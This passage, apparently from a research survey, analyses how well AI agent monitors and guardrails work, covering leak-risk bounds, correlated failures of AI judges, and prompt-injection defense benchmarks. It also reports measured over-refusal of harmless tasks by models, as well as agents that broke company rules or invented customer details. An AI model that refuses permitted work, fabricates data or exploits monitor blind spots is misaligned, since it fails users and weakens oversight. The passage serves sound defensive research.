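The worst-case risk is 30%. In this solution the redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, so the two ways of leaking never coincide and their probabilities add up. If the facts are independent, the chance of a leak through A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

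0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

A company that blocks files with a risk of 30% or more would block this file under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence. The true risk could be lower than both figures. It would be 20% if the redaction tool failed only when A was harmless.

Extra information can change the decision. If the company knew that a leak through A was at least as likely when B was sensitive as when it was not, the two ways of leaking would sometimes have to occur together. The worst-case risk of a leak would then be 28%, and the company could send the file.

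Assuming independence is more dangerous when several things must fail together. Suppose a redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing on a file, and the agent runs it twice on the same file. Independence implies a 1% chance that both runs fail, but a tool that overlooks a name once will probably overlook it again, so the true chance may still be 10%. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified medical example with a larger error. Independence puts the probability of heart disease at 0.07%, while the known links between symptoms and test results put it between 1.5% and 2.1%, more than 20 times higher.

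### A faster bound that can only overestimate

For 30 facts, the exact calculation would have to cover more than a billion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a shortcut called a semidefinite relaxation. It keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, which makes 465 numbers for 30 facts. These are enough to express the rules, because any rule can be split into steps with at most two inputs. For a merge, for example,

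P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The method arranges the numbers in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that, with each fact counted as 1 when true and 0 when false, the average square of any weighted sum of the facts and a constant can't be negative. The computer then finds, in polynomial time, the matrix that gives the highest probability of a leak.

The computed worst-case probability of a leak can be too high but never too low. Every distribution that matches the base facts produces a matrix that passes the test and has the same probability of a leak, so the search always covers the true worst case. The result can be too high because the search may also cover matrices that no distribution could produce. For example, suppose three facts are each true half the time. At least two of them always agree, so on average a pair can disagree at most two-thirds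 of the time, but the matrix test alone would let every pair disagree 75% of the time.

The monitor can therefore overestimate risk in two ways:

true risk ≤ exact worst case ≤ relaxed bound.

The relaxed bound differs from the exact worst case because it is calculated loosely, and more computing can remove that difference. However precisely it is computed, the exact worst case still differs from the true risk because it assumes the worst about unknown correlations. In one example from Wang, Halalingaiah and their co-authors, the exact answer is a range, from 34% to 42%, because the available facts allow any value in between.

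### What the recorded runs measured

The first 197 runs come from the 200 shell-command tasks in *InterCode* (2023), a benchmark for interactive coding. None of these runs sent data anywhere, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues added a final step that shares the output. The other 377 come from ATBench, a set of 500 agent runs described in *AgentDoG* (2026). Language models wrote the user requests, agent replies and tool responses in the ATBench runs, which average about nine turns.

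Solko-Breslin and colleagues excluded runs with more than 12 input facts and rules combined so that they would have an exact answer for comparison. They generated the classifier ranges and redaction failure rates at random.

The table shows each method's "utility" and "security" at a risk threshold of 20%. Utility is the share of the method's blocks that were correct, meaning that the exact worst-case risk was over the threshold. Security is the share of runs over the threshold that the method blocked. Praline, the system of Wang, Halalingaiah and their co-authors, also computes worst-case bounds.

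| Method | Utility, InterCode | Security, InterCode | Utility, ATBench | Security, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simulation assuming independence | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| Yes-or-no facts | 0.986 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

At thresholds of 50% and 80%, the relaxation again had perfect scores, except for a utility of 0.983 on ATBench at 80%. The relaxation averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run, while Praline averaged 1.0 seconds on InterCode and 7.2 on ATBench. Praline lost utility when it reached the 15-second limit and fell back on a looser bound.

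Independence only partly explains the simulation's low security. The simulation also drew each probability at random from its range, whereas the worst case uses the top of the range. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the top of each range instead, the simulation's security on InterCode rose from 0.600 to 0.958 at the 20% threshold, from 0.702 to 0.830 at 50% and from 0.636 to 0.939 at 80%. The random draws had therefore caused most of the missed blocks at the 20% and 80% thresholds.

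A utility of 1.000 means that the relaxation never blocked a run that the exact calculation would have allowed. The score therefore measures how loose the relaxation is, but not how often assuming the worst case blocks runs whose true risk is acceptable. If a file has a true risk of 20% and a worst-case risk of 30%, blocking it at a threshold of 25% counts as correct. The experiment could not have measured how often this happens, because its probabilities were random and do not describe real files. The score also does not use ATBench's safe and unsafe labels, most of which came from language models, with people checking the disputed ones.

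Utility also does not measure what share of safe runs the monitor blocks. A monitor that blocks ten unsafe runs and ten safe ones has a utility of 0.5, whether there were ten safe runs in total or a thousand. Utility gives equal weight to a blocked contract and a blocked lunch menu.

The monitor is designed to give feedback that lets the agent try another approach after a block, but an agent in a recorded run cannot react. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that this is a basic limit of recorded runs. Two systems can produce identical recorded runs and risk scores, yet after a block one agent stops safely while the other proposes a new violation. Preventing all violations then takes more interventions in the second system, and no analysis of unblocked runs can distinguish the two. In 389 paired reruns with and without one guardrail, Ray found 29 attacks that succeeded only without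 it and 22 that succeeded only with it.

### The value of knowing the correlations

In a second test on the InterCode tasks, Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified how some of the facts were related. In the version with the most correlation, all input files tended to be sensitive together, while redaction failures were independent. They recalculated the exact worst case under these conditions and included the same information in the relaxation. The simulation still treated everything as independent.

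| Threshold | Utility, assuming independence | Utility, relaxation with correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.606 | 0.982 |
| 50% | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| 80% | 0.853 | 1.000 |

Both methods had perfect security, but at the 20% threshold about four in ten of the blocks made under independence were unnecessary. Positive correlation lowers the risk of a merged file because the cases in which each source file is sensitive overlap. If two files each have a 15% chance of being sensitive, the merged file has a 28% chance under independence and a 15% chance if they are always sensitive together. The correlation in the test must have been stronger than the basic condition in the paper's formulas, which rules out only negative correlation. That condition permits independence, so under it the worst case could not have fallen below the independent estimate.

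The result also suggests how much the worst-case assumption can reduce utility. Without the correlation information, a worst-case monitor would have blocked every run that the independence method blocked, and possibly more. Its utility at the 20% threshold would therefore have been at most 0.606, apart from small simulation errors. The relaxation reached 0.982 because it used the correlation information.

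Measurements of real AI checkers suggest that their errors often lie between independence and the worst case. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested rules and language-model judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. The table counts a referral to a human as a catch.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Both miss, worst case |
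|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 10.5% |

Designers who assume the worst case treat the second check in either pair as adding no protection. With Yang's data for the two judges and a 95% confidence limit, they could lower the assumed rate of joint misses from about 13% to about 7%. They could lower it much further for the rules and the judge. These rates apply to actions like those in the test, but an attacker could look for actions that both checks miss.

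Other studies of language models find similar overlaps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, though if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied simple classifiers to models' internal activations to judge whether statements were true, then compared pairs of models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell but the share rose slightly. Using models from different families may therefore help very little, so designers need to measure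 how often two checks fail together.

### Why the bound grows with the length of a run

Every merge can add to the worst-case risk. Suppose an agent combines files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive:

| Number of files | Always sensitive together | Independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| 25 | 2% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 100% |

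In the worst case, no two files are ever sensitive at the same time, so their probabilities add up. With 50 files at 2% each, exactly one would always be sensitive. This would be odd for a folder of similar documents, but those probabilities alone do not rule it out.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that the bound can approach 100% on long runs, even when every initial probability is tiny. A better relaxation would not help, because the exact worst case grows too. Their experiments hardly test this problem because they exclude large graphs. A monitor could ask the user for approval when the calculation becomes too large, but frequent requests would tire users.

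In *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) define the correlation gap as the ratio of the worst-case result to the independent one. They prove that for merges it never exceeds e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The ratio for the 50 files is 1.57. But when harm requires several things to all go wrong, the gap can grow exponentially. If five checks each miss 10% of leaks, the chance that all five miss the same leak is 0.001% under independence and 10% in the worst case. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using the gap to decide how much to spend on learning the correlations.

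For merges, a small gap between the worst-case and independence estimates can be misleading, because the true risk may be far below both. At a threshold of 20%, a worst-case monitor blocks the merged file once it contains 11 of the files in the table. A monitor that assumes independence blocks it at 12, so switching to it would let the agent merge one more file. But if the files are always sensitive together, the risk stays at 2% and neither monitor needs to block the merge.

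Knowing the common causes would help much more, as in Bertsimas and Sim's model of correlated errors. If the 50 files came from five projects, and each project's files were either all sensitive or all harmless, the worst-case risk would be 10%.

Long runs also need rules for more commands. Solko-Breslin and colleagues modeled some shell commands by hand, but agents often write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can list in advance. Treating an unfamiliar script as if it mixes all its inputs into every output adds merges that may never have happened.

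### Cases that a monitor cannot tell apart

A monitor may also lack the one fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. Suppose two suppliers ask for the same contract, and only one has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the monitor cannot see the list of signed agreements, it cannot tell the two cases apart.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove that no decision rule can handle both cases correctly. Because the information is identical, the probability p of allowing the action must be the same in each. The chance of wrongly allowing the unsafe action is p and the chance of wrongly blocking the safe one is 1 − p, so

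p + (1 − p) = 1.

A deterministic rule is always wrong in one of the two cases, and a randomized rule can only divide the error between them. The theorem does not show how often such pairs of cases occur. If 99 of 100 requests that look alike are safe, blocking them all stops one leak and 99 legitimate contracts.

Ray proves a related result for whole populations of cases. For a fixed set of information and a fixed rate of missed violations, no combination of rules or models can reduce over-blocking below a certain minimum rate. More information can lower this minimum but never raises it. The result assumes that blocking does not change what the agent proposes next.

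Ray also tested 23 AI judges on descriptions of 97 harmless tasks and 35 malicious goals. A calibration method set each judge's threshold to meet a target for missed violations. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of the malicious goals and blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything.

This is partly due to the judges and partly due to the small calibration sets. Ray calibrated the judges on half of the items at a time, which left 17 or 18 malicious goals. The method adds one imaginary miss as a precaution, so 18 examples cannot support a target below 1/19, or 5.3%, even for a judge that catches every one. To meet the 10% target, a judge could not miss any of them. With more labeled examples, the same judges could have met the same targets while blocking fewer harmless tasks.

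The monitor receives the same information about both suppliers, so more examples would not help it distinguish them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that additional verification can remove this kind of ambiguity. If the monitor could look up the signed agreements, it could release the first contract and hold back the second. Without that lookup, a better solver can bring its bound closer to the exact worst case, but the company will still either lose safe contracts or accept some leaks.

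## Experiments on agents that must finish tasks under constraints

A recorded run cannot show what an agent would have done if a constraint had blocked one of its actions. Several groups have run live experiments in simulated workplaces, where a blocked agent can try something else and the researchers check at the end whether it finished the job. The results vary widely. In one experiment, agents with a guardrail hardly ever finished a task without breaking a rule. In another, guardrails stopped every violation they covered, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, a common test of agents under attack, the measured loss in performance from a defense ranges from none to about nine-tenths.

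### Counting only the safe successes

An agent can complete a task and still break a rule on the way. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, therefore split success into two parts:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate.

Counting safe completions separately from all completions changes how much capability a guardrail appears to remove. Suppose an agent without a guardrail completes 60 of 100 customer requests but skips the required identity check on 25 of them. With a guardrail, it completes 40, all with the check. Total completions fall by 20, but safe completions rise from 35 to 40. The drop of 20 overstates the lost capability because the baseline of 60 includes 25 requests that the company never wanted completed without the check.

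If some of the 25 customers could not have proved their identity, any safe agent would have had to turn them away. The safe success rate can also rise even when the guardrail wrongly stops safe completions. A rise from 35 to 40 could mean that the guardrail made 15 unsafe completions safe and stopped 10 that were already safe.

### A language model as the checker

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 simulated conversations on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings or orders for a simulated customer under written company rules. They tested two small open models with three agent designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, running each combination of task, model and design three times.

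In the simplest design, the model acts directly. In the other two, the same model makes a plan, proposes an action, and then checks the proposal. If it rejects the proposal, it receives its own criticism and tries again, up to three times per turn. After a third rejection, the system carries out the last proposal so the conversation can continue. The table compares the simplest design with the one whose checker also has the company's rules in its instructions.

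| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Safely completed, no checker | Safely completed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checker lowered completion in only one of the four cases, by 3.4 points, and it never lowered safe success, which was already between 0% and 2.6% without it. The low safe success rates therefore show that the checker failed to make these agents safe, not that it reduced their capability.

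Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in the setting with that figure, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, about 21% of runs still ended in an unsafe success. Forced acceptance explains little of this, because only 28 conversations, under 1.5% of those with a checker, reached three rejections in a row, and only one of them ended in success. The checker must therefore have approved most of the actions that the later audit counted as violations.

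The audit may have been too strict. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations were "integrity leaks", in which the agent used a customer identifier it had not obtained from the company's system. The agent had plainly invented the details in some of these runs, but the definition could also cover an identifier the customer had just typed in.

The airline results raise the same doubt. According to the paper's breakdown, at most 26.4% of GPT-OSS-20B's airline runs contained any violation. Successful runs with a violation made up about 24% of all runs and nearly all of the successes, so failed runs hardly ever contained one. Perhaps this model could succeed only by breaking rules, but the same pattern would appear if the audit flagged a step that every completed booking change requires.

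Sah and colleagues also report low recovery after a block, from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in airline tasks to near zero in retail. The near-zero figure rests on three cases. The 21% is the share of runs with at least one intervention that ended in success of any kind. Across both designs with a checker, runs with no rejection and no tool error also succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with a rejection but no tool error. The success rate fell to 7.7% for runs with both. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a block, since harder tasks probably cause more rejections and more errors.

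The clearest drawback was extra computation. The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the simplest design. Some of the increase came from the added planning step, which the experiment did not separate from the checking.

Task completion stayed low even when the agent had more turns. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% with a 15-turn limit and 5.2% with a 30-turn limit, with no further gain at limits of up to 80 turns. The same model had completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment, also with a 15-turn limit. Sah and colleagues attribute this difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but the difference is several times larger than any effect of the checker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding among the 38 studies it reviewed,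 but notes that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

### Ordinary code as the checker

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested "symbolic" guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code. For example, before an agent cancels a ticket, the code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer asking. If a check fails, the agent receives a message identifying the rule it was about to break.

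Hong and colleagues studied three simulated jobs: airline customer service (50 tasks), an in-car voice assistant (100 tasks) and an assistant for medical records (300 tasks). Every version of the agent had the full rules in its instructions. To count violations by agents without a guardrail, they ran the same checks silently in the background.

| Job and model | Runs breaking a rule, no guardrail | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, with guardrail |
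|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

In another set of 50 medical tasks, a simulated user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule. The agent broke one in 62% of runs with the same tools and in 78% with a more generic set. With the guardrail, the violation rate was zero in every setting, but this was guaranteed because the code that defines a violation also blocks it.

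Completion rose in every comparison, but not every gain is statistically significant. The car assistant's gain is significant, but the two airline gains are not, and GPT-5's amounts to one task. The medical gain is significant relative to the version in the table, but not relative to the version with generic tools, which completed 64% of tasks. An airline test with 50 tasks could easily miss a real loss of several points. The guardrail also changed some of the tools. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools required the agent to provide an extra piece of information, such as the customer's ID, and this may have raised completion by itself.

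A guardrail can raise completion partly because breaking a rule often ruins the task. Some simulated airline customers ask for refunds they are not entitled to. An agent that grants one reaches the wrong result, and a block gives it a chance to correct the mistake. Hong and colleagues found this pattern when they read the runs, though they did not test it by withholding the explanations. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, however, an agent that invented a customer's details could still leave the booking exactly as the benchmark required. Blocking such an action can lower completion but cannot raise it, unless the agent finds a proper way to finish.

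Both checkers gave the agent a reason for each block, so explanations alone cannot account for the different results. The second experiment used much more capable models. Its checker was also exact, because code that compares two customer IDs doesn't miss a mismatch or block a match.

That exactness also limits what the experiment shows about how conservative constraints affect capability. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the 126 rules they examined, nearly always with simple checks. The rest require judgment, and the experiment left them out. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could enforce a rough version of this rule by blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would also block compensation for a customer who asks to be paid back for a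 ruined trip. The finding that enforcement did not reduce capability applies to rules that code can check exactly, where the check and the rule differ little or not at all.

Few benchmarks allow researchers to measure that gap. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe". Without a precise rule, researchers cannot determine whether a blocked action was safe.

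### One benchmark, very different costs

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In the attacked version, some of the content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains hidden instructions from an attacker, which is called indirect prompt injection. Researchers report utility, the share of tasks completed, and attack success, the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

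Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, compared their defense with ten others using GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, compared their defense, TAS, with five others using larger models. In the table, the GPT-4o-mini figures come from Wen and colleagues and the rest from Pan and colleagues. Each cell gives utility, then attack success, in percent.

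| Defense | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 / 30.7 | 56.7 / 47.5 | 76.9 / 6.8 |
| Progent | 63.4 / 7.2 | 62.7 / 46.5 | 76.9 / 6.1 |
| DRIFT | 58.5 / 1.3 | 30.6 / 15.8 | 41.5 / 5.1 |
| CaMeL | 30.0 / 0.0 | – | – |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3 / 0.0 | – | – |
| AGENTSYS | 64.4 / 0.8 | – | – |
| Tool firewalls | – | 52.8 / 12.7 | 64.3 / 4.9 |
| GuardAgent | – | 34.9 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 1.4 |
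| AgentSentinel | – | 10.2 / 5.0 | 14.6 / 4.4 |
| TAS | – | 63.3 / 3.9 | 76.4 / 1.4 |

With GPT-5.2, utility ranges from 14.6% to 76.9% depending on the defense. The largest loss was with GPT-4o-mini, whose utility fell from 63.5% to 6.3% under IsolateGPT, which runs each application in its own sandbox. The relative loss depends little on the model. GuardAgent, in which a second AI agent reviews the first, kept 62% of GPT-4o's utility and 65% of GPT-5.2's. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan made in advance and checks any departure from it, kept 54% with both. But when an agent is very weak, the loss can be impossible to see. Pan and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B completed about 11% of the tasks without a defense and between 9.5% and 11.1% with one.

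Who runs the test seems to matter more. DRIFT kept 92% of the agent's utility when Wen and colleagues ran it and 54% when Pan and colleagues did. The two groups used different models, but in Pan and colleagues' results DRIFT reduced utility by the same proportion whichever model was used. Differences in configuration are a more likely cause. Both groups were testing DRIFT as a competitor, so neither had a strong incentive to find its best settings.

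CaMeL's result needs the same caution. This defense uses one model to plan and call tools, and a second, without tool access, to read untrusted content. Wen and colleagues ran its published code with GPT-4o-mini and measured a benign utility of 29.97%, less than half the undefended rate. They attribute the loss to CaMeL's rigid execution paths. However, a design that relies heavily on planning may lose more utility with a small model than other designs do, so the figure is weak evidence of how much utility a stronger agent would lose with CaMeL. The figure also comes from a competitor, so it cannot replace the loss that CaMeL's developers report.

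Progent enforces whatever limits on tool calls someone has written for it, so its results probably reflect the quality of those rules. In the test by Wen and colleagues, it cut attack success by about three-quarters with almost no loss of utility. In the test by Pan and colleagues, it also caused no loss of utility, but with GPT-4o it stopped hardly any attacks, as would happen with a permissive set of rules. Reporting only utility would make both versions look equally good.

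A defense may also be a poor fit for the benchmark. AgentSentinel's developers designed it to intercept sensitive operations by agents that operate a computer. Pan and colleagues measured a task failure rate of 28% with GPT-5.2 under the developers' own test protocol, but on AgentDojo, 85% of tasks remained unfinished.

Tests of AGENTSYS with parts removed show that what a system does after blocking an action also matters. The main agent in AGENTSYS never reads raw tool output. It states in advance which fields it needs, such as names and email addresses, and a temporary second agent extracts them. If the temporary agent attempts an action with outside effects, a checker reviews it. If the checker rejects the action, the system removes from the data anything that looks like an instruction and restarts the extraction.

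| Version of AGENTSYS | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| Rejection ends the subtask | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| All data cleaned, no checker | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| Main agent reads raw output | 62.5% | 8.6% |

Ending the subtask at the first rejection lowered utility by 6.7 points compared with cleaning the data and retrying. Cleaning everything in advance lowered utility by 13.5 points, because it also removed information the agent needed, and it lowered attack success by only 0.6 points.

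The complete system did slightly better than no defense. Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to the main agent's shorter and tidier working memory. The undefended agent did much worse on long tasks, where tool output piles up. The checks themselves may still have reduced performance. When the main agent read raw output as usual but kept the checker and the cleaning, its benign utility was one point lower than the undefended agent's, a difference of about one task out of 97.

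### A shared risk budget for the whole task

TAS gives each task a single risk budget, B. Every step has an estimated cost, and the total so far, C, reduces what is left for later steps. Before a step, the system samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action, estimates the cost of each and averages the 11 highest. It allows the action only if

average of the highest costs ≤ B − C.

If the action fails this test, the system restores the state from before the action, rules the action out and lets the agent propose another. After repeated failures, for example three, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task. A cutoff, α, determines how many outcomes are averaged. At α = 0.95, the average includes only about the worst 5%, much like conditional value at risk in optimization. An action that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous therefore gets a high average. B limits a running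 total of estimated harm, while the budget Γ limits how many things go wrong.

Fixed rules set part of each action's cost. Reading a document has a base cost of 0.5, which the rules multiply by 0.8 because reading changes nothing, giving 0.4. An email to an outside address has a base cost of 12, which they multiply by 1.8 for sending and again by 1.8 for the outside recipient, giving 38.9. A language model's risk score then adjusts these figures. Pan and colleagues recommend a budget of 20. Without the adjustment, one outside email would exceed it, and 50 harmless reads would use it up. A shared budget can thus penalize long tasks, as the worst-case bounds on chains of commands do.

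To find good values for the budget B and the cutoff α, Pan and colleagues used Agent Security Bench, another test of agents under attack. They varied B from 5 to 160, plus a practically unlimited budget of 10,000, with α fixed at 0.95. They then varied α from 0.25 to 0.99 with B fixed at 20. With all four models, a larger budget raised utility and lowered safety. A lower cutoff did the same, because the average then included more ordinary outcomes, which made risky actions look milder.

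They concluded that a budget of about 20 and a cutoff of about 0.95 offer a practical balance. They chose this setting from the same curves and then used it for their main results on the same benchmark, so those results may be somewhat too favorable, since the setting may suit these particular tasks and attacks. Choosing the setting on one set of tasks and measuring the capability loss on another would be a cleaner test. The AgentDojo results come closer to this because the sweep did not use AgentDojo.

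At the recommended setting, the budget barely changed task completion when nobody was attacking. GPT-5.2 completed 94.75% of the tasks with the budget and 94.50% without it. Under direct attacks, which place the attacker's instructions in the user's request, the budget lowered attack success from 81% to 48%. A company that could not accept 48% would need a smaller budget, and smaller budgets lowered utility in the sweep. TAS also uses 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mainly because of the sampling.

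Within the group of 11 outcomes, the system gives more weight to higher costs, but at α = 0.95 the largest weight is only about 5% greater than the smallest, so removing the weights should change little. Yet in the paper's test, GPT-4o's success without attacks fell from 79.5% to 63.8% when the weights were removed. Either the version without weights differed in some other way, or the results vary a lot from run to run, which would also make the smaller differences between defenses less reliable.

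### Scores that multiply utility by security

For Agent Security Bench, Pan and colleagues combine capability and safety in a single score, net resilient performance:

score = success without attacks × (1 − attack success).

Multiplying an agent's task success rate by the share of attacks it resists correctly gives a low score to an agent that refuses everything and to one that obeys every attacker. Between those extremes, the score can mislead by ranking a capable agent that is often hijacked above a weaker one that is hijacked much less. Under indirect attacks, GPT-4o without a defense completed 80% of its tasks and 62% of the attacks succeeded, for a score of 30.4. Qwen2-72B, a weaker model, completed 22% of its tasks with TAS and 17% of the attacks succeeded, for a score of 18.3.

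The same formula, applied to the AgentDojo results, gives GPT-5.2 a score of 71.7 with no defense and 49.3 with GuardAgent, even though GuardAgent cut attack success from 6.8% to 1.4%. Whether that protection is worth losing a third of the agent's utility depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. The formula does not account for that harm, because it treats a hijacked task as no worse than an unfinished one.

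The score also rises least for a given drop in attack success when the agent is already fairly safe. Lowering attack success from 62% to 61% raises the score by 2.6%, while lowering it from 2% to 1% raises the score by only 1.0%, even though that change halves the number of successful attacks.

Multiplying an agent's task completion rate by its safety rate does not give the share of runs that are both complete and safe. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks and behaves safely in 60% of its runs, the product is 36%, but the actual share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the completed and safe runs overlap. Finding it requires counting individual runs. When those counts are unavailable, comparing the utility of defenses that meet the same safety threshold is more informative than the product. With GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, only TAS and GuardAgent kept attack success below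 2%, with utilities of 76.4% and 50.0%, respectively.

### A guardrail on an agent with a critic

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts individual runs. Its guardrail filters what the agent reads, checks its proposed actions and limits its tools. After signs of an attack, the guardrail withdraws tools, starting with the most dangerous, and returns them step by step after periods of safe behavior. The paper tests it on 200 tasks, with and without attacks, using DeepSeek-V3.2. A language model judged whether each run was safe, unsafe or a failure to respond meaningfully.

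For a single agent, the guardrail lowered the completion rate only from 95.3% to 94.3%, averaged over all conditions. In a multi-agent design, where a critic reviews each action and can ask for up to two revisions, the guardrail lowered the rate from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues interpret this larger drop as blocked unsafe completions rather than lost capability, because the share of attacked tasks that ended both complete and safe rose from 48.1% to 59.4%.

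Completion also fell when nobody was attacking, from 81.5% to 69.5%. The table converts the published percentages for these runs into counts and includes a simpler alternative in which the agent received only written safety instructions.

| Protection | Safe outcomes | Unsafe outcomes | No meaningful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 73 | 37 |
| Written safety instructions | 127 | 59 | 14 |
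| SAFEHARNESS | 95 | 44 | 61 |

The guardrail led to 29 fewer unsafe outcomes and five more safe ones than no protection, which fits the interpretation of Lin and colleagues. Compared with written instructions, it led to 15 fewer unsafe outcomes but also 32 fewer safe ones. The guardrail therefore does reduce safe outcomes if the alternative is an agent with good instructions. Under attack, the gap in safe outcomes was much smaller, at 62.3% for the instructions and 59.4% for the guardrail, and the guardrail cut successful attacks from 29.2% to 20.2%.

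The counts of safe outcomes also include correct refusals, so they don't directly measure useful work. In the full benchmark of 2,000 tasks, 63% cannot be completed safely, and the correct response is to refuse. Safe outcomes could therefore rise through correct refusals while the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks.

It is unclear why the loss was larger in the multi-agent design. Lin and colleagues counted fewer blocked actions in that design (709) than for the single agent (1,152), which contradicts their suggestion that the critic leads to more blocks by adding to the checking. Perhaps each block did more damage because the critic's objections had already used up some of the permitted revisions.

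### Refusals by the model itself

Agents also refuse harmless tasks without any outside guardrail, because they are trained to refuse dangerous requests. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, measured this on 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks in a simulator with 53 general tools. The agent chose its own tools in one version, while in the other the researchers supplied the right tool for each step, so the agent only had to decide whether to proceed and fill in the details.

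| Model | Harmful refused, own tools | Harmless refused, own tools | Harmful refused, tools supplied | Harmless refused, tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 8.3% | 91.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 10.0% | 95.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 1.7% | 78.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 19.0% | 40.0% | 8.3% |

With the tools supplied, GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused nearly the same share of harmful tasks, but GPT-5-Mini also refused 21 of the 60 harmless ones, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused none. Most of GPT-5-Mini's false refusals were therefore unnecessary for refusing that share of harmful tasks. Ma and colleagues call the Qwen model's result a "zero-cost safety policy". However, the test had only 60 harmless tasks, so a model that wrongly refuses almost 5% of such tasks could still have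 refused none.

Some apparent refusals probably happen because the agent can't do the task. When Qwen3-32B had to choose its own tools, it refused a larger share of harmless tasks than of harmful ones. Its refusals of harmless tasks fell by more than half when the researchers supplied the tools. Ma and colleagues argue that when a task exceeds an agent's ability to plan, the failure can look like a refusal. Such failures would also make a weak agent appear safer on difficult harmful tasks.

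TAS's reported "false positive rate" on AgentDojo also mixes tasks the defense stopped with tasks the agent failed for other reasons. Pan and colleagues define the rate as the share of harmless cases that a defense wrongly flags as risky. But their figures for GPT-4o are exactly 100% minus utility, so every unfinished task counts as a false alarm. Even the agent with no defense, which has nothing to raise an alarm, has a rate of 43.26%. A better measure would count only tasks that the defense stopped and the agent would otherwise have finished.

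A model's own refusals also affect the measured capability loss from an outside guardrail, because the "undefended" baseline already includes them. If GPT-5 refuses a harmless task on its own, a guardrail that would have blocked the same task appears not to reduce capability. If a later model accepted the task, the same guardrail would show a measurable loss.

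## What coding agents in daily use show

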